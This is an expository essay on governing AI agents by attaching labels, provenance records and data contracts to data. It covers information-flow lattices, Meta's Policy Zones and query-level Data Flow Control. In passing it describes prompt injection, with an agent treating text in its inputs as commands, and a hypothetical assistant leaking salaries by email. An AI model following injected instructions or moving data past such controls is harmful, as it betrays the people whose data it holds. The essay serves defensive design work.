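# Attaching provenance and meaning to data rather than to agents in AI oversight

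## Rules on agents and rules on data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task on someone's behalf, using tools to open files, query databases, send messages and run code. Organisations limit what agents can do mainly through agent permissions, which are rules on who may act. Each permission allows a particular agent or account to read a particular resource or call a particular tool.

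An approach decades older than language models attaches the rule to the data instead of the agent. A data artifact (any identifiable piece of data, such as a file, a table row, a message, a software package or a trained model) carries a machine-readable statement of where it came from, what it means, who may receive it or what others may derive from it. Software checks that statement when the data move or when a program acts on them. For example, a rule on payroll data governs what may happen to the salaries after an agent has used its permission to open the file.

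### When every access passes its check

Suppose a company lets an assistant read the payroll file and send email so that it can answer questions about pay. A personnel manager, who is allowed to see everyone's salary, asks it to reply to a supplier's question about project costs. The assistant includes a table of each engineer's salary in the reply. It was permitted to read the file and to send the email, but neither permission covers moving data from the file into a message, so neither enforces the company's rule that salaries stay inside the company. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the general point in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, that permission at one boundary of a workflow does not establish permission at the next, so access to a document need not include authority to transmit it.

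The company can try to fix this with more permission rules. If it bars every agent that reads payroll from sending email, the leak stops, but those agents can no longer email Alice her own payslip. If it limits the assistant to internal addresses, Alice's payslip can still reach Bob. Finer rules help only if the software preserves them at every step. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who approves sending one particular summary to one recipient. The policy records both limits correctly, but the system then issues a credential that effectively allows the holder to send any mail. The mail service accepts the credential as valid, and no remaining check prevents the summary, or any other text, from going to someone else.

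Copying causes a related problem. Sandhu's 1993 tutorial on the older research, *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives an example in which Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick copies the contents into a new file. Because he created that file, he may share it with anyone, including Harry. If Dick uses a text editor that Harry wrote, the editor could make the copy without Dick's knowledge. The equivalent of Harry's editor for AI agents is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the data it reads as instructions. An agent that follows those instructions is still using permissions its owner gave it.

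Write permissions can go wrong in the same way as read permissions. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it a licence to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records with debugging output. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for each write. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. An AI agent that uses its owner's access to carry out a stranger's request is in much the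 same position.

Hardy's remedy, however, was a better kind of permission called a capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user with no capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it. So the confused deputy alone does not show that rules on data are needed. The payroll leak is stronger evidence, because the manager could rightly give the assistant capabilities for both the payroll file and the mailbox, and the salaries would still leak.

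### Denning's lattice

Three techniques attach rules to data. Information-flow control labels data, carries the labels over to everything derived from the data, and checks the labels before anyone releases or acts on the data. Provenance is a record of where a data artifact came from and which steps and inputs produced it. A data contract is a machine-readable agreement between the producer and users of a dataset about its structure, meaning and quality.

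Information-flow control has the most developed theory. A label is a machine-readable mark of an artifact's sensitivity, trustworthiness or permitted purpose. Most labels concern confidentiality (who may learn the data) or integrity (how far the data may be trusted to influence decisions). Sandhu illustrates the difference with a payroll system, where confidentiality keeps an employee from finding out the boss's salary and integrity keeps employees from changing their own.

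The rule for carrying labels along comes from Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Her complaint about the access controls of the day was that they governed immediate access to objects and ignored the paths that information could take afterwards. Her model has a finite set of security classes, which play the part of labels. A relation A → B means that information of class A may flow into an object of class B. An operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. If a program computes a value from inputs with classes A₁ to Aₙ and puts it in an object of class B, the flow is secure only if

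A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

Denning showed that, under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, which is an ordered set in which any two classes have a least upper bound (the lowest class into which both may flow) and a greatest lower bound. The operator ⊕ must be the least upper bound. The class of a result must be at least as restrictive as the class of each input, because otherwise a program could compute a + b with b set to zero and so move a to a place where it may not go. The class must also be no more restrictive than necessary. If a and b may each flow into a class, a program can already copy both there and multiply them, so their product must be allowed there too.

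Now let the assistant write a memo from two inputs. The payroll file is confidential and trusted. A web page on industry salaries is public and untrusted. Confidentiality labels run public → internal → confidential, because information may always move somewhere more restricted. Integrity labels run trusted → untrusted, because sound figures may go into a scratch file while doubtful figures may not go into the accounts. The memo's labels are therefore:

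- Confidentiality: confidential ⊕ public = confidential.
- Integrity: trusted ⊕ untrusted = untrusted.

The memo cannot go to the supplier, although the web page alone could have. It also cannot be used to determine next month's pay, although the payroll file alone could have been.

Labels can also be sets of categories, in which case ⊕ is the union. Denning's example is a database with a list of names in one class and a list of salaries in another. Name–salary pairs belong to a third class, and the database can release names to some people, salaries to others and pairs to fewer still. But by the second half of the argument for least upper bounds, anyone who may receive both names and salaries may also receive the pairs. With fixed clearances, a plain lattice therefore cannot express a rule that lets someone see each list but not the two joined. Sandhu describes a commercial policy of roughly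 this kind, the Chinese Wall, under which a consultant may study any one bank but may not then look at a competitor. Under such a policy, access must change with what the reader has already seen.

Information can flow without being copied. If b starts at 1, then after the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", b reveals whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning calls this an implicit flow, and her rule requires the class of the condition to flow into everything the condition controls. An assistant that replies "yes" to the supplier only if some engineer earns above a threshold likewise discloses payroll information without copying a figure. Zhou and Zhang describe a corresponding problem for integrity. A source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release conveys almost no information, but its answer can cause confidential data to leave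 the organisation.

Two policies from the 1970s turn labels into rules for running programs. Bell–LaPadula protects confidentiality and Biba protects integrity. In the form that Sandhu gives them, each compares the program's label with the label on the data:

| Policy | A program may read data only if | A program may write data only if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula | its clearance is at least as high as the data's confidentiality | its clearance is no higher than the data's confidentiality |
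| Biba | its integrity is no higher than the data's integrity | its integrity is at least as high as the data's integrity |

Bell–LaPadula would block the payroll leak, because a program running at the confidential level cannot write to a public mailbox. Biba would have protected the Tymshare billing file if someone had marked it as high-integrity, because a compiler running at a lower level on a user's behalf could not have overwritten it. Sandhu presents the label rules as necessary conditions in addition to the ordinary table of access rights, so an operation must be allowed by both.

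Under the Bell–LaPadula write rule, a person with secret clearance is trusted to write an unclassified document and leave the secrets out, but a program is not, because it may contain a Trojan horse. An AI agent counts as a program under this rule, even when it does a clerk's work.

This protection can also restrict so much data that ordinary work stops. In several of the early systems that Denning reviewed, an object's class could rise but never fall. One confidential sentence makes a document confidential, then every document that draws on it, and so on. The remedy for this problem, known as label creep, is declassification, an authorised decision to loosen a confidentiality label so that data can reach more people. A lattice cannot represent such a decision. If secret data may go to a reviewer and the reviewer may publish, then the ordering implies that secret data may be published directly,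 which the reviewer is there to prevent. Sandhu notes that designers usually handle such cases as exceptions outside the lattice. The lattice rules therefore carry restrictions forward reliably, but somebody must still judge when to lift one.

The labels don't cover every flow of information. Denning left out covert channels, in which one program signals to another through a side effect such as the load on the machine. Sandhu reports that these channels can carry several million bits per second if nobody takes steps against them.

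### Records of origin and agreements on meaning

A provenance record keeps the history from which someone could reach the kind of verdict that a label states in brief. The standard form is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted as a web standard in 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines it around three types. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is whatever bears responsibility, whether a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the word is broader here than in "AI agent".

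*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures and traces the chart's origins through its provenance record. One activity produced regional totals from a government dataset and a list of regions, and a second activity made the chart from those totals. Derek, acting on behalf of a chart company, was responsible for both. The blogger learns from the record which inputs to examine and whom to ask, but nothing in it stopped the newspaper from printing a wrong chart.

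A PROV record is also only as reliable as whoever writes it. An attestation, a signed statement about a data artifact, can show who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may still be wrong. PROV also does not settle when one thing derives from another. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never applies it. The activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Information-flow control needs a rule for such cases. Sandhu explains that a designer who does not know what a program does internally must assume that anything the program read could have reached anything it wrote. A language model processes all of its input together, so the two approaches can give very different lists of sources for the same sentence.

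Data contracts deal with another kind of error, in which the sender and the recipient interpret the same data differently. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025), an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, cites the Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999. Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds, NASA's navigation software read the figures as newton-seconds, and the $328 million spacecraft burned up in the Martian atmosphere. The figures came from the right supplier and reached the right recipient, so neither a permission nor a record of origin would have revealed the error.

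A data contract would have stated the unit. For factory sensor data, *A Governance Model for IoT Data in Global Manufacturing* (2026) proposes contracts that specify which fields a message must contain, what each field means and in what unit, how its timestamps work, who owns it, and which later changes count as breaking the agreement. Bitol's *Open Data Contract Standard (ODCS)* (2025) offers a general template covering the schema, data quality, roles and service levels. Software can check the structure automatically, but it usually cannot check whether the person who wrote "newton-seconds" in the contract was right about the sensor.

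### The case for starting from the data

Schneier makes the broadest argument for applying these ideas to AI. Agents now execute transactions and operate infrastructure with little supervision, so bad data lead to bad actions before a person can notice. He concludes that AI security should be organised around integrity, which he divides into four kinds: integrity of inputs, processing, storage, and context. Integrity of context means that data flow only in ways that respect the expectations under which they were collected. The tools he names include digital signatures that make the lineage of data traceable, formats that make meaning explicit, and constraints on information flow.

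The later essay *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (Schneier, 2025) adds that people should keep their personal data in a store separate from the AI system, where they can see what the assistant uses and correct it. In 2026, SC Media quoted Schneier as saying, "Without integrity, no company should let AI access its sensitive data."

This diagnosis is persuasive, but the design is loosely specified. Schneier's list of integrity failures runs from a faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX to biased pictures from an image generator, and no single check on data would catch both. He also doesn't propose dropping permissions, since he praises Solid, a system of personal data stores with granular access controls.

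*MAIF* (Narajala, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) is more concrete. It proposes "artifact-centric" agents, which work by moving durable files from one state to another. The files use a new format, the Multimodal Artifact File Format, that stores data with numerical representations of its meaning, access lists, and a chain of signed records of every change. Each record includes a hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the data. The paper describes the result as "data that monitors itself".

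That overstates what a file can do. The program that opens it has to verify the hashes and enforce the access lists, and if a program copies out only the text, the copy has neither protection. A matching hash also shows only that the content has not changed since someone signed it, not that the content is true. The reported benchmarks cover properties such as speed, compression and the detection of altered blocks, but not whether an agent that works with these files leaks less or resists injected instructions. The paper calls its implementation production-ready, but its roadmap schedules one of the central features, the cryptographic link between data and their meaning, for a phase running from 2026 to 2028.

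The third proposal, *The Data Artifact Management (DAM) Protocol for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), would attach a "governance envelope" to every artifact, listing its provenance, who may read it, when it is valid and how long to keep it. The protocol separates the governing software's records, which no agent may write or delete, from the agent's own output and from outside data. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols, and has no standing as a standard. Sato calls the version of 30 June 2026 a placeholder, and its section on the envelope is still a stub.

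The envelope has no rule for working out the restrictions on a derived artifact from those on its inputs, whereas Denning supplied one. The draft also does little about poisoned input beyond letting auditors trace it in the log afterwards.

All three share a priority that some database researchers summarize as governing data flows, not access. The opposing view starts with the agent, by establishing which agent is acting and for whom, and then applies least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs. This prevents an agent without access to the production database from deleting it, however the rows are labeled.

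In the founding paper of information-flow control, Denning separated the right to access information from the right to disseminate it, and concluded that a practical system needs controls on both. Zhou and Zhang likewise treat the two kinds of control as complementary. Neither work establishes how much each contributes in practice, which depends on what goes wrong.

### Eight ways to fail

The failures that matter for this comparison fall into eight modes:

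1. Forbidden combination or release: an agent may read each piece of data, but joins them or sends them where they must not go.
2. Injected instruction: a model treats text in the data it reads as a command.
3. Malformed or misread data: the data have the wrong structure, or the recipient takes them to mean something else.
4. Fabricated record: someone or something invents data and passes them off as real.
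5. Harm not visible in the content: the data cause damage although inspecting them reveals nothing wrong.
6. Genuine provenance on a harmful artifact: the record of origin is true, and the artifact is malicious anyway.
7. Missing, lost or unenforced label: a rule exists, but the label is absent, drops off on the way or goes unchecked.
8. Harmful action that breaks no data rule: an agent does damage, such as deleting a database, without violating any restriction on the data.

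To find out which of these a system can stop, one has to ask what is attached to the data, who attaches it, where software checks it, and what the check catches and misses. In the payroll example, the company could attach a confidentiality label to the file and check for it at the mail server. The check would catch the table of salaries only if the assistant's software had copied the label from the file to the message.

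## Meta's Policy Zones and privacy labels that follow the data

At a company with millions of datasets, most of the work of labeling data is carrying each label from the original file to everything that people and programs later make from it. Meta built Policy Zones to do this, and it is the largest documented deployment of information-flow control. Policy Zones is part of Privacy Aware Infrastructure, a wider set of tools that Meta also uses to find out what data it holds and trace where the data goes.

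Meta wanted to enforce purpose limitation. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, by Meta engineer Marsala (2025), defines this as using data only for the purposes that the company disclosed when it collected them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation makes this a legal duty. The payroll rule concerned who could see the salaries, whereas purpose limitation can forbid a use even to someone who already holds the data for a good reason. Motherboard gives the example of phone numbers that Facebook users supplied to secure their logins, which Facebook also used for friend suggestions and provided to advertisers.

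In 2022 Motherboard published a leaked document in which Facebook's privacy engineers compared the company's data to ink poured into a lake. They wrote that they could not confidently promise "we will not use X data for Y purpose". A spokesperson replied that the document left out the company's extensive controls and did not show that the company was breaking the law. Company representatives conceded that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data. They added that the data of users who had refused its use for advertising already travelled with an opt-out flag, which is effectively a label.

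### The limits of access lists

Before Policy Zones, Meta protected its datasets with access control lists, which give permissions to agents by listing who may open each dataset. These lists don't specify what the data may be used for, so to limit use by purpose, engineers have to keep the data for each purpose in a separate dataset and give access only to those who may use it for that purpose. Whenever a job reads one dataset and writes another, someone then has to set the second dataset's list to match the first. In its first post on Policy Zones, Meta reports that this did not scale to requirements that crossed dozens of systems, where shared code often handled data collected for different purposes. Engineers could also write the checks into the code as "if" statements, but then they had to audit the code again as it changed.

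Meta next added data lineage, a provenance record that maps which datasets feed into others. Lineage helped engineers find the copies, but not in real time, and people still had to audit many datasets one by one. Access lists can still work at a small scale, where Meta calls separation viable. A firm with one payroll file and two reports, for example, could reasonably keep them apart and do nothing more.

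### One dataset, from the app to the warehouse

In a later post, Meta follows some messaging data through its data warehouse, the store it uses for analytics and AI training. The data are not the messages themselves but facts about them, such as when Messenger delivered each one. Meta uses them to improve performance and detect abuse. They pass through these steps:

1. An engineer attaches the label MESSAGING_DATA to the logger, the piece of code that records the events. The label is only a name. A separate central configuration lists the purposes it allows, and Meta controls who may create such a label, attach it or remove it.
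2. The logger writes to a message queue. Policy Zones verifies that the queue carries the same label before another system loads the data into dated tables in the warehouse.
3. A scheduled job counts how many messages each user sent that day. It reads the table message_metadata and writes to the table messages_sent. A parser intercepts the job's query, which is in the database language SQL, and extracts its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them.
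4. The Policy Evaluation Service checks the flow. Depending on the policy, it tests whether the job's purpose is one that the label allows, whether the output table carries the label too, and whether the job has checked that users consented.
5. If the flow passes, the service issues a cryptographically signed token. The machines that run the query hand the token to the Warehouse Permission Service, which makes the final decision on access to the tables.

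The permission service is older than Policy Zones. It used to receive each request separately, as "read table A by identity X" or "write table B by identity Y", with no information linking the two. The token now identifies the read as part of a flow that satisfies the rules on MESSAGING_DATA. Meta therefore kept its permissions and added this context to them. Meta (2026) also relies on permissions for its own AI agents, and these depend on who is acting, what the action is and which data asset it touches.

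The fourth step applies Denning's rule that derived data must be at least as restricted as their sources. For purposes, this comes down to an intersection. If a job reads sources whose labels allow the sets of purposes P₁ to Pₙ, its own purpose p must satisfy

p ∈ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

Suppose messaging data may be used only for spam detection and reliability, and a second dataset only for reliability and advertising. A job that joins the two may use them only for reliability. Adding a source can remove permitted purposes but never add one, so nobody can make messaging data available for advertising by combining it with less restricted data.

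However, the purpose check evaluates each label separately. If both labels allow reliability work, the check allows the join even when the combined data reveals something that neither table did alone. Preventing this requires a rule about the combination itself, as with Denning's name–salary pairs.

If messages_sent lacks the label, Policy Zones may add it automatically when the engineer's intention is clear from context. Otherwise it stops the engineer with an error message and suggested fixes. Meta's first post illustrates the choices with imaginary data about bananas. A rule allows the data to be used for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. A web request reads the banana database and writes to two logs. The engineers label the request and one of the logs, and delete the code that sends banana data to the other. Policy Zones only records violations while they do this.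 Once they have dealt with every violation, they switch it to enforcement, and it blocks any new write to an unlabelled destination.

The SQL parser can't analyze processing that engineers wrote in a general-purpose programming language. Meta tries to reconstruct the data flows in these programs by logging what a program reads and matching it to what the program later writes. Where that fails, Meta falls back on the separate datasets that Policy Zones was meant to replace. Systems without Policy Zones also keep the old checks. Meta runs one version of Policy Zones for the warehouse and another for ordinary program code, and a requirement set in one is "eventually mirrored" in the other.

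### Models that inherit a label

Meta trains spam filters on the same messaging data. When a training workflow reads a labelled table, the Policy Evaluation Service applies the table's label to the workflow. Everything the workflow then writes, including temporary tables and the finished model, gets the same label. Engineers also register each model under a "model type" that identifies its business purpose, and the type messaging_spam_filter has the label MESSAGING_DATA.

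The model's label matters because engineers often start a new model from an old one. If a team loaded the spam filter as the starting point for an advertising model, it would be reading an artifact labelled MESSAGING_DATA, and the check should refuse unless advertising is among that label's purposes. Because the filter's billions of internal numbers might still hold traces of particular messages, the label applies without anyone having to work out whether they do, a question researchers often cannot answer.

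Policy Zones makes this check when a workflow requests a dataset or a model, rather than for each row. Meta compares it to checking an SQL statement. The check covers permitted use, not quality, so a model can still learn something harmful from a correctly labelled dataset. The section on subliminal learning discusses this problem.

In October 2025 Meta described how it extends the system to generative AI, with its AI glasses as the example. A wearer can look at a building and ask what it is, and the question and answer pass through the Meta AI app. Meta traces such an interaction across four stretches:

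- between the components of its web servers;
- from the web servers through the loggers to the warehouse;
- to and from the language model, where it records which version of the model ran, what went in and what came back;
- from warehouse tables into training jobs and the model versions those jobs produce.

Meta's software connects the stretches by logging each write under the same key as the reads that fed it. Engineers use the resulting map to decide where to put Policy Zones. A training job that draws on the protected interactions may start only if every dataset it uses is permitted for that purpose. One forbidden table among hundreds blocks the job until someone removes the table or resolves the conflict.

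The post describes enforcement mainly at the point where data enters training. For calls to a language model, it describes logging inputs and responses, which helps investigators afterwards. It does not explain how a label on a trained model would restrict who may receive the model's answers. This gap matters more for a chatbot than for a spam filter, because a chatbot can restate what it learned.

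### Large numbers and a missing one

Meta reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, from hundreds of thousands of distinct queries. Its batch jobs perform trillions of user-consent checks an hour. A single flow can fall under hundreds of policy requirements. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) reports that the lineage graph has billions of connections. IAPP's *Automating Purpose Limitation with Meta, Microsoft, and LinkedIn* (2025), a privacy conference programme entry, lists similar efforts at Microsoft and LinkedIn next to Meta's.

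These figures show that the idea can work outside a laboratory, which was long in doubt. Myers and Liskov wrote in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* that information-flow control "has been difficult to put into practice". Meta needed years to connect its systems, and at first the checks took too much computing power for its busiest ones. Simpler labels and changes to its programming languages made the checks ten times as efficient. A single complex requirement can still occupy hundreds or thousands of engineers.

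But the figures measure the system's volume, not its accuracy. Meta's posts up to June 2026 don't report how often Policy Zones lets forbidden flows through, how often it blocks legitimate ones, or how often the labels are wrong. At this volume, the missing error rates could matter a good deal. If the system handled 20 million flows a day and wrongly passed one in a million, 20 forbidden flows would get through daily. The true rate may be far lower or far higher, and no outsider can tell.

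### Deciding what a field means

Every check depends on a correct label at the source, and a dataset's name may not reveal what the label should be. A field called religious_views in *Facebook Dating*'s records is easy to label. Meta (2025) describes how a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, proposes a label for such a field and a developer confirms or corrects it. Above a certain confidence, the software can assign the label without a developer's review. A plain 64-bit number is harder to label because it might be a time or a user's identifier.

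Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) gives an example that shows the seventh failure mode in its simplest form. A field called "age" holds a person's age in one table, and in another it holds how long a computer should keep a temporary copy of some data. Labelling the second as personal would needlessly restrict a whole pipeline. Failing to label the first would let personal data travel unprotected, and every later check would approve it because there would be no label to enforce.

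Meta now settles about 85% of these classifications with fixed rules and sends the remaining 15% or so, which are new or ambiguous, to a language model that uses roughly 400 times as much computation. Showing the model the code that defined the field, and where the data came from and went, reliably fixed the "age" error, while rewording its instructions did not. The software also hides any existing privacy label from the model, which could otherwise copy it.

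Meta measures its classifiers' precision (how much of the data they flag is truly sensitive) and recall (how much of the sensitive data they flag), but publishes neither figure. It reports that one classifier missed much of a sensitive category but still scored high on overall accuracy, because it labelled almost everything as non-sensitive and sensitive data were rare. In another case, a broad new rule let the system classify more fields automatically but made it miss more sensitive ones. Engineers caught this in a trial run and narrowed the rule. People still decide the reference labels used to test the classifiers, and a person must approve any new rule that could weaken protection.

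### Label creep and the ways out of it

Even correct labels can restrict data more than necessary. Suppose an engineer counts active accounts by country and consults message_metadata only to leave out test accounts. The result contains no messaging data, but by default it must still carry the MESSAGING_DATA label because the query read a labelled table. Every report built on that result must carry the label too. Some of those reports will serve purposes that the label does not allow, and Policy Zones will block them.

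The default is strict because a table that a query uses only as a filter can still leak information through one of Denning's implicit flows. A system that tracks whole tables cannot easily tell which filters reveal something, so it has to restrict them all. Labeling columns, rows or single cells reduces unnecessary restrictions, since a query that never touches the sensitive column need not inherit its label, but it also creates more labels to assign and maintain. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by another Meta engineer, lists this choice of granularity among the main design challenges. Language models make label creep worse, as the section on FIDES explains.

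Meta's main remedy is to stop a label from spreading to an output, which it calls reclassification. This is a form of declassification that concerns purpose instead of secrecy. Meta originally tried to avoid it by writing the exceptions into elaborate policies, but engineers struggled to understand why the system had blocked their work. Meta then switched to plain labels with no hierarchy and handled the fine distinctions through reclassification.

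That made the rules easier to follow but the exceptions much more important. In Meta's first post, reclassification covers flows in which the sensitive data are not used or passed on, which an engineer can often confirm by reading the code. The later post extends it to data that someone has transformed until they are no longer sensitive. Approved methods include review by human experts and differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Even with differential privacy, someone must decide how much noise is enough. Meta limits which methods are available for each label and keeps the safeguards separate from Policy Zones. If a reviewer wrongly approves a reclassification, though, the data lose their label and later checks will not flag them.

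Myers and Liskov proposed leaving this decision to the users who own the data, each of whom could loosen their own restrictions. At Meta, the company's engineers and reviewers decide. A user whose messages are used to compute a statistic has no say in whether the statistic still counts as messaging data.

Training workflows provide another way around a label's restrictions. The system infers a workflow's label from its inputs as long as they do not conflict, but an engineer can override the result by hand, either in the workflow or through the model type. Some manual override is hard to avoid, because a list of input tables does not show what a model is for. But the engineer who overrides the label may well be the one who wants the job to run. Meta describes safeguards for reclassification and restrictions on who may remove a label from a dataset, but it does not describe a separate review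 for these overrides.

People also have to turn the legal text into labels and allowed purposes. In *From Legalese to Logic*, Kirti and Shivalingaiah (2026) call this work slow, error-prone and difficult to validate. Both work at Meta, where they have given part of the job to a language model that breaks a requirement into tasks and searches the lineage graph for affected datasets. They report that it can fail through misinterpretations or gaps in the lineage, and that human judgement is still essential.

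### When Meta changes the purpose

All these safeguards limit the use of data to purposes that Meta has written down. In June 2026, Meta changed one of those purposes. It had used records sent by other businesses, such as what people buy or which games they play on other websites, to choose advertisements. In *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026), Meta said it would also use them to shape people's Feeds and its AI's answers. For example, someone who bought a tent might see more videos about camping.

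Meta stressed that it was collecting nothing new and that people could still turn this personalisation off. At the same time, it removed a separate setting that had let people disconnect the records from their accounts. eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) points out that the two settings did different things. Meta has not said that the remaining setting will also disconnect the records from accounts, or that turning off personalisation deletes anything. According to Android Authority, businesses can still send the records after a user opts out, and Meta can still use them to improve its services.

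Meta has not disclosed whether Policy Zones governs these records. If it does, the new use could require only a small technical change. The allowed purposes are stored in a central configuration, separate from the label, so Meta could add "AI responses" to the list without changing any dataset. The Policy Evaluation Service would then allow flows it had previously blocked, and it would be working correctly both times. Someone who had shopped for a tent when those records were used only for advertising would have no technical protection against the new use.

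How broadly Meta words a purpose matters as much as which purposes it lists. An AI answer about tents is a new use of the data if the configured purpose is "advertising", but was already allowed if the purpose is "personalisation". *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, from Open Terms Archive, which records changes to online terms, notes a still wider purpose in another update. That purpose, "developing and improving AI at Meta", covers posts, comments, conversations with the AI and information from partners. A label that allowed all of that would exclude little that an AI team was likely to want.

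Companies may have good reason to revise the purposes for which they use data. A new way to detect fraud, for example, may need data that a firm collected before anyone had thought of the method, and a system that froze every original purpose would forbid that use. But Policy Zones cannot distinguish a revision that users would accept from one that they would not. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Meta was making privacy a centrepiece of its new assistant, Muse. Better enforcement can make such a promise more credible, but only for the uses that Meta has agreed to rule out.

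Regulators and courts can judge the purpose, so whether it is allowed may depend on where a user lives. Punto Informatico's *Meta usa i dati esterni per l'AI e il feed* reported that the June change left out Europe for now. A record of the same tent purchase could shape an AI answer in Chicago but not in Milan. Policy Zones could enforce either rule equally well.

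## Data Flow Control and rules on how database results are derived

Policy Zones checks whether a job may read one table and write to another. It doesn't examine what the job does with the rows in between, so it can't enforce a rule about the calculation itself. For example, US tax law lets a business deduct at most 50% of the cost of a meal. An AI agent preparing a tax return has to read every receipt, including those for meals, and write to the expenses table, but it must not deduct the full $100 for a $100 dinner.

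*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) uses this agent as its main example. The framework of the same name restricts how a database may derive a result rather than who may read a table. Administrators write policies in a language called PGN, and a program called Passant builds the policy checks into each query before the database runs it.

DAPLab's *Data Flow Control* (2026), a post from the Columbia University laboratory where Summers and Wu work, explains why existing database tools are poorly suited to enforcing the meal limit. An access rule can't hide the steak dinner, because the agent has to consider every receipt. An ordinary constraint on the expenses table can reject a percentage above 100, but it can't check whether the expense was a meal, because the category is in the receipts table. Developers can write custom code that runs whenever a table changes, but Summers and Wu consider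 such code hard to maintain as rules accumulate.

### Writing down a derivation

A rule about derivations needs an exact description of how a database produced each row of a result. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) provides one, the provenance polynomial, which gives every input row a name. When the database joins two rows, matching a row in one table with a row in another, the polynomial multiplies their names because the result needs both. When a result can arise in several ways, or adds up several rows, the polynomial adds the terms.

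Suppose an employee table has a row a for Alice, and a receipts table has two rows that belong to her, r₁ for $30 and r₂ for $40. A query matches each receipt with its owner and adds up the amounts, giving $70 for Alice. The provenance of that result is

a·r₁ + a·r₂.

A plain list of the contributing rows would lose information. In an example from Green and colleagues, two result rows of a query both draw on the input rows r and s, so their lists would be identical, but their polynomials are 2s² + rs and 2r² + rs. If r turns out to be unreliable, the first result survives because two of its three derivations use only s. The second does not, because all three of its derivations use r.

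Databases rearrange queries to run them faster, which causes a problem for policies. Instead of matching both receipts with Alice and then adding, the database may add the receipts first and match the total with Alice once. The answer is still $70, but the polynomial is now a·(r₁ + r₂), which contains three names instead of four. A policy that required at least four inputs would allow the query on one day and block it on another, depending on how the database ran it, which neither the agent nor the administrator chose.

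Summers and Wu avoid this by multiplying out the brackets. Both versions then give the same two monomials (products without any addition inside them), a·r₁ and a·r₂, and policies may refer only to this collection. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025), an earlier paper on the same project, treated the monomials as a set. The 2026 version uses a "bag", a set that keeps duplicates, so a policy can also count how often something contributed.

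A policy names the tables it concerns, a condition, and what should happen to a result row that fails. If M(o) is the bag of monomials for a result row o, and B is the condition, the database may return o only if

B(M(o)) is true.

The condition usually calculates a value from the monomials, such as the number of different people whose receipts contributed, and compares it with a limit. If a row fails, Passant can remove it, cancel the whole query, or pass the row to a function the administrator wrote.

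### Three rules for the tax agent

The tax agent submits a query that reads each receipt, estimates what share of it was for business, and inserts a row into the expenses table. Summers and Wu write three policies for it and apply them to a meal receipt that the agent has assigned a business share above 50%.

| Rule | When it applies | A result row is allowed only if | If not | The meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
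| Private | A query reads receipts | it combines receipts from at least two people, or the account running the query is a superuser | Remove the row | Passes |
| Grounded | A query writes to expenses | it derives from a receipt with the same identifier | Cancel the query | Passes |
| Law-abiding | A query reads receipts and writes to expenses | the receipt is not for a meal, or the business share is at most 50% | Remove the row | Fails |

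The meal therefore never reaches the expenses table. The taxpayer loses the half that the law allows, unless the agent responds to the warning by resubmitting the expense at 50%.

The grounding rule requires more than matching values. DAPLab points out that Passant would cancel the query even if the agent typed in an expense that happened to match a real receipt in every detail, because the new row would not come from the receipts table. The rule therefore rejects an expense that a language model fills in from memory, even if it is correct.

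The meal passes the privacy rule only because Summers and Wu assume that the agent inherits the role of its user, who is a superuser (an account with full administrative rights). The meal's row comes from one receipt and so from one person, which the first half of the condition forbids. Every expense comes from a single receipt, so without the superuser role the rule as written would remove every expense the agent tried to file. But the role exempts the agent from the rule entirely, so the agent could also put raw receipts in a report, which is the privacy violation that Summers and Wu set out to prevent.

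So this rule on data still depends on who is asking, and a badly chosen agent permission can disable it. An administrator could write a narrower exemption, because PGN conditions can use data from any table accessible to the database, including roles and consent records. But somebody has to notice that the broad exemption covers the agent as well as the person it works for.

### What labels could not express

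Under Denning's lattice, a total computed from confidential receipts stays confidential until a person declassifies it. The privacy rule instead lets the administrator state in advance what makes a total safe to release, and the database tests every result against that condition.

The condition still has to be well chosen. If the minimum is two people, a published total might cover only Alice and Bob, and Alice could subtract her own spending to learn exactly what Bob spent. Summers and Wu cite guidance from a US federal statistics committee that sets the minimum at three for public reports.

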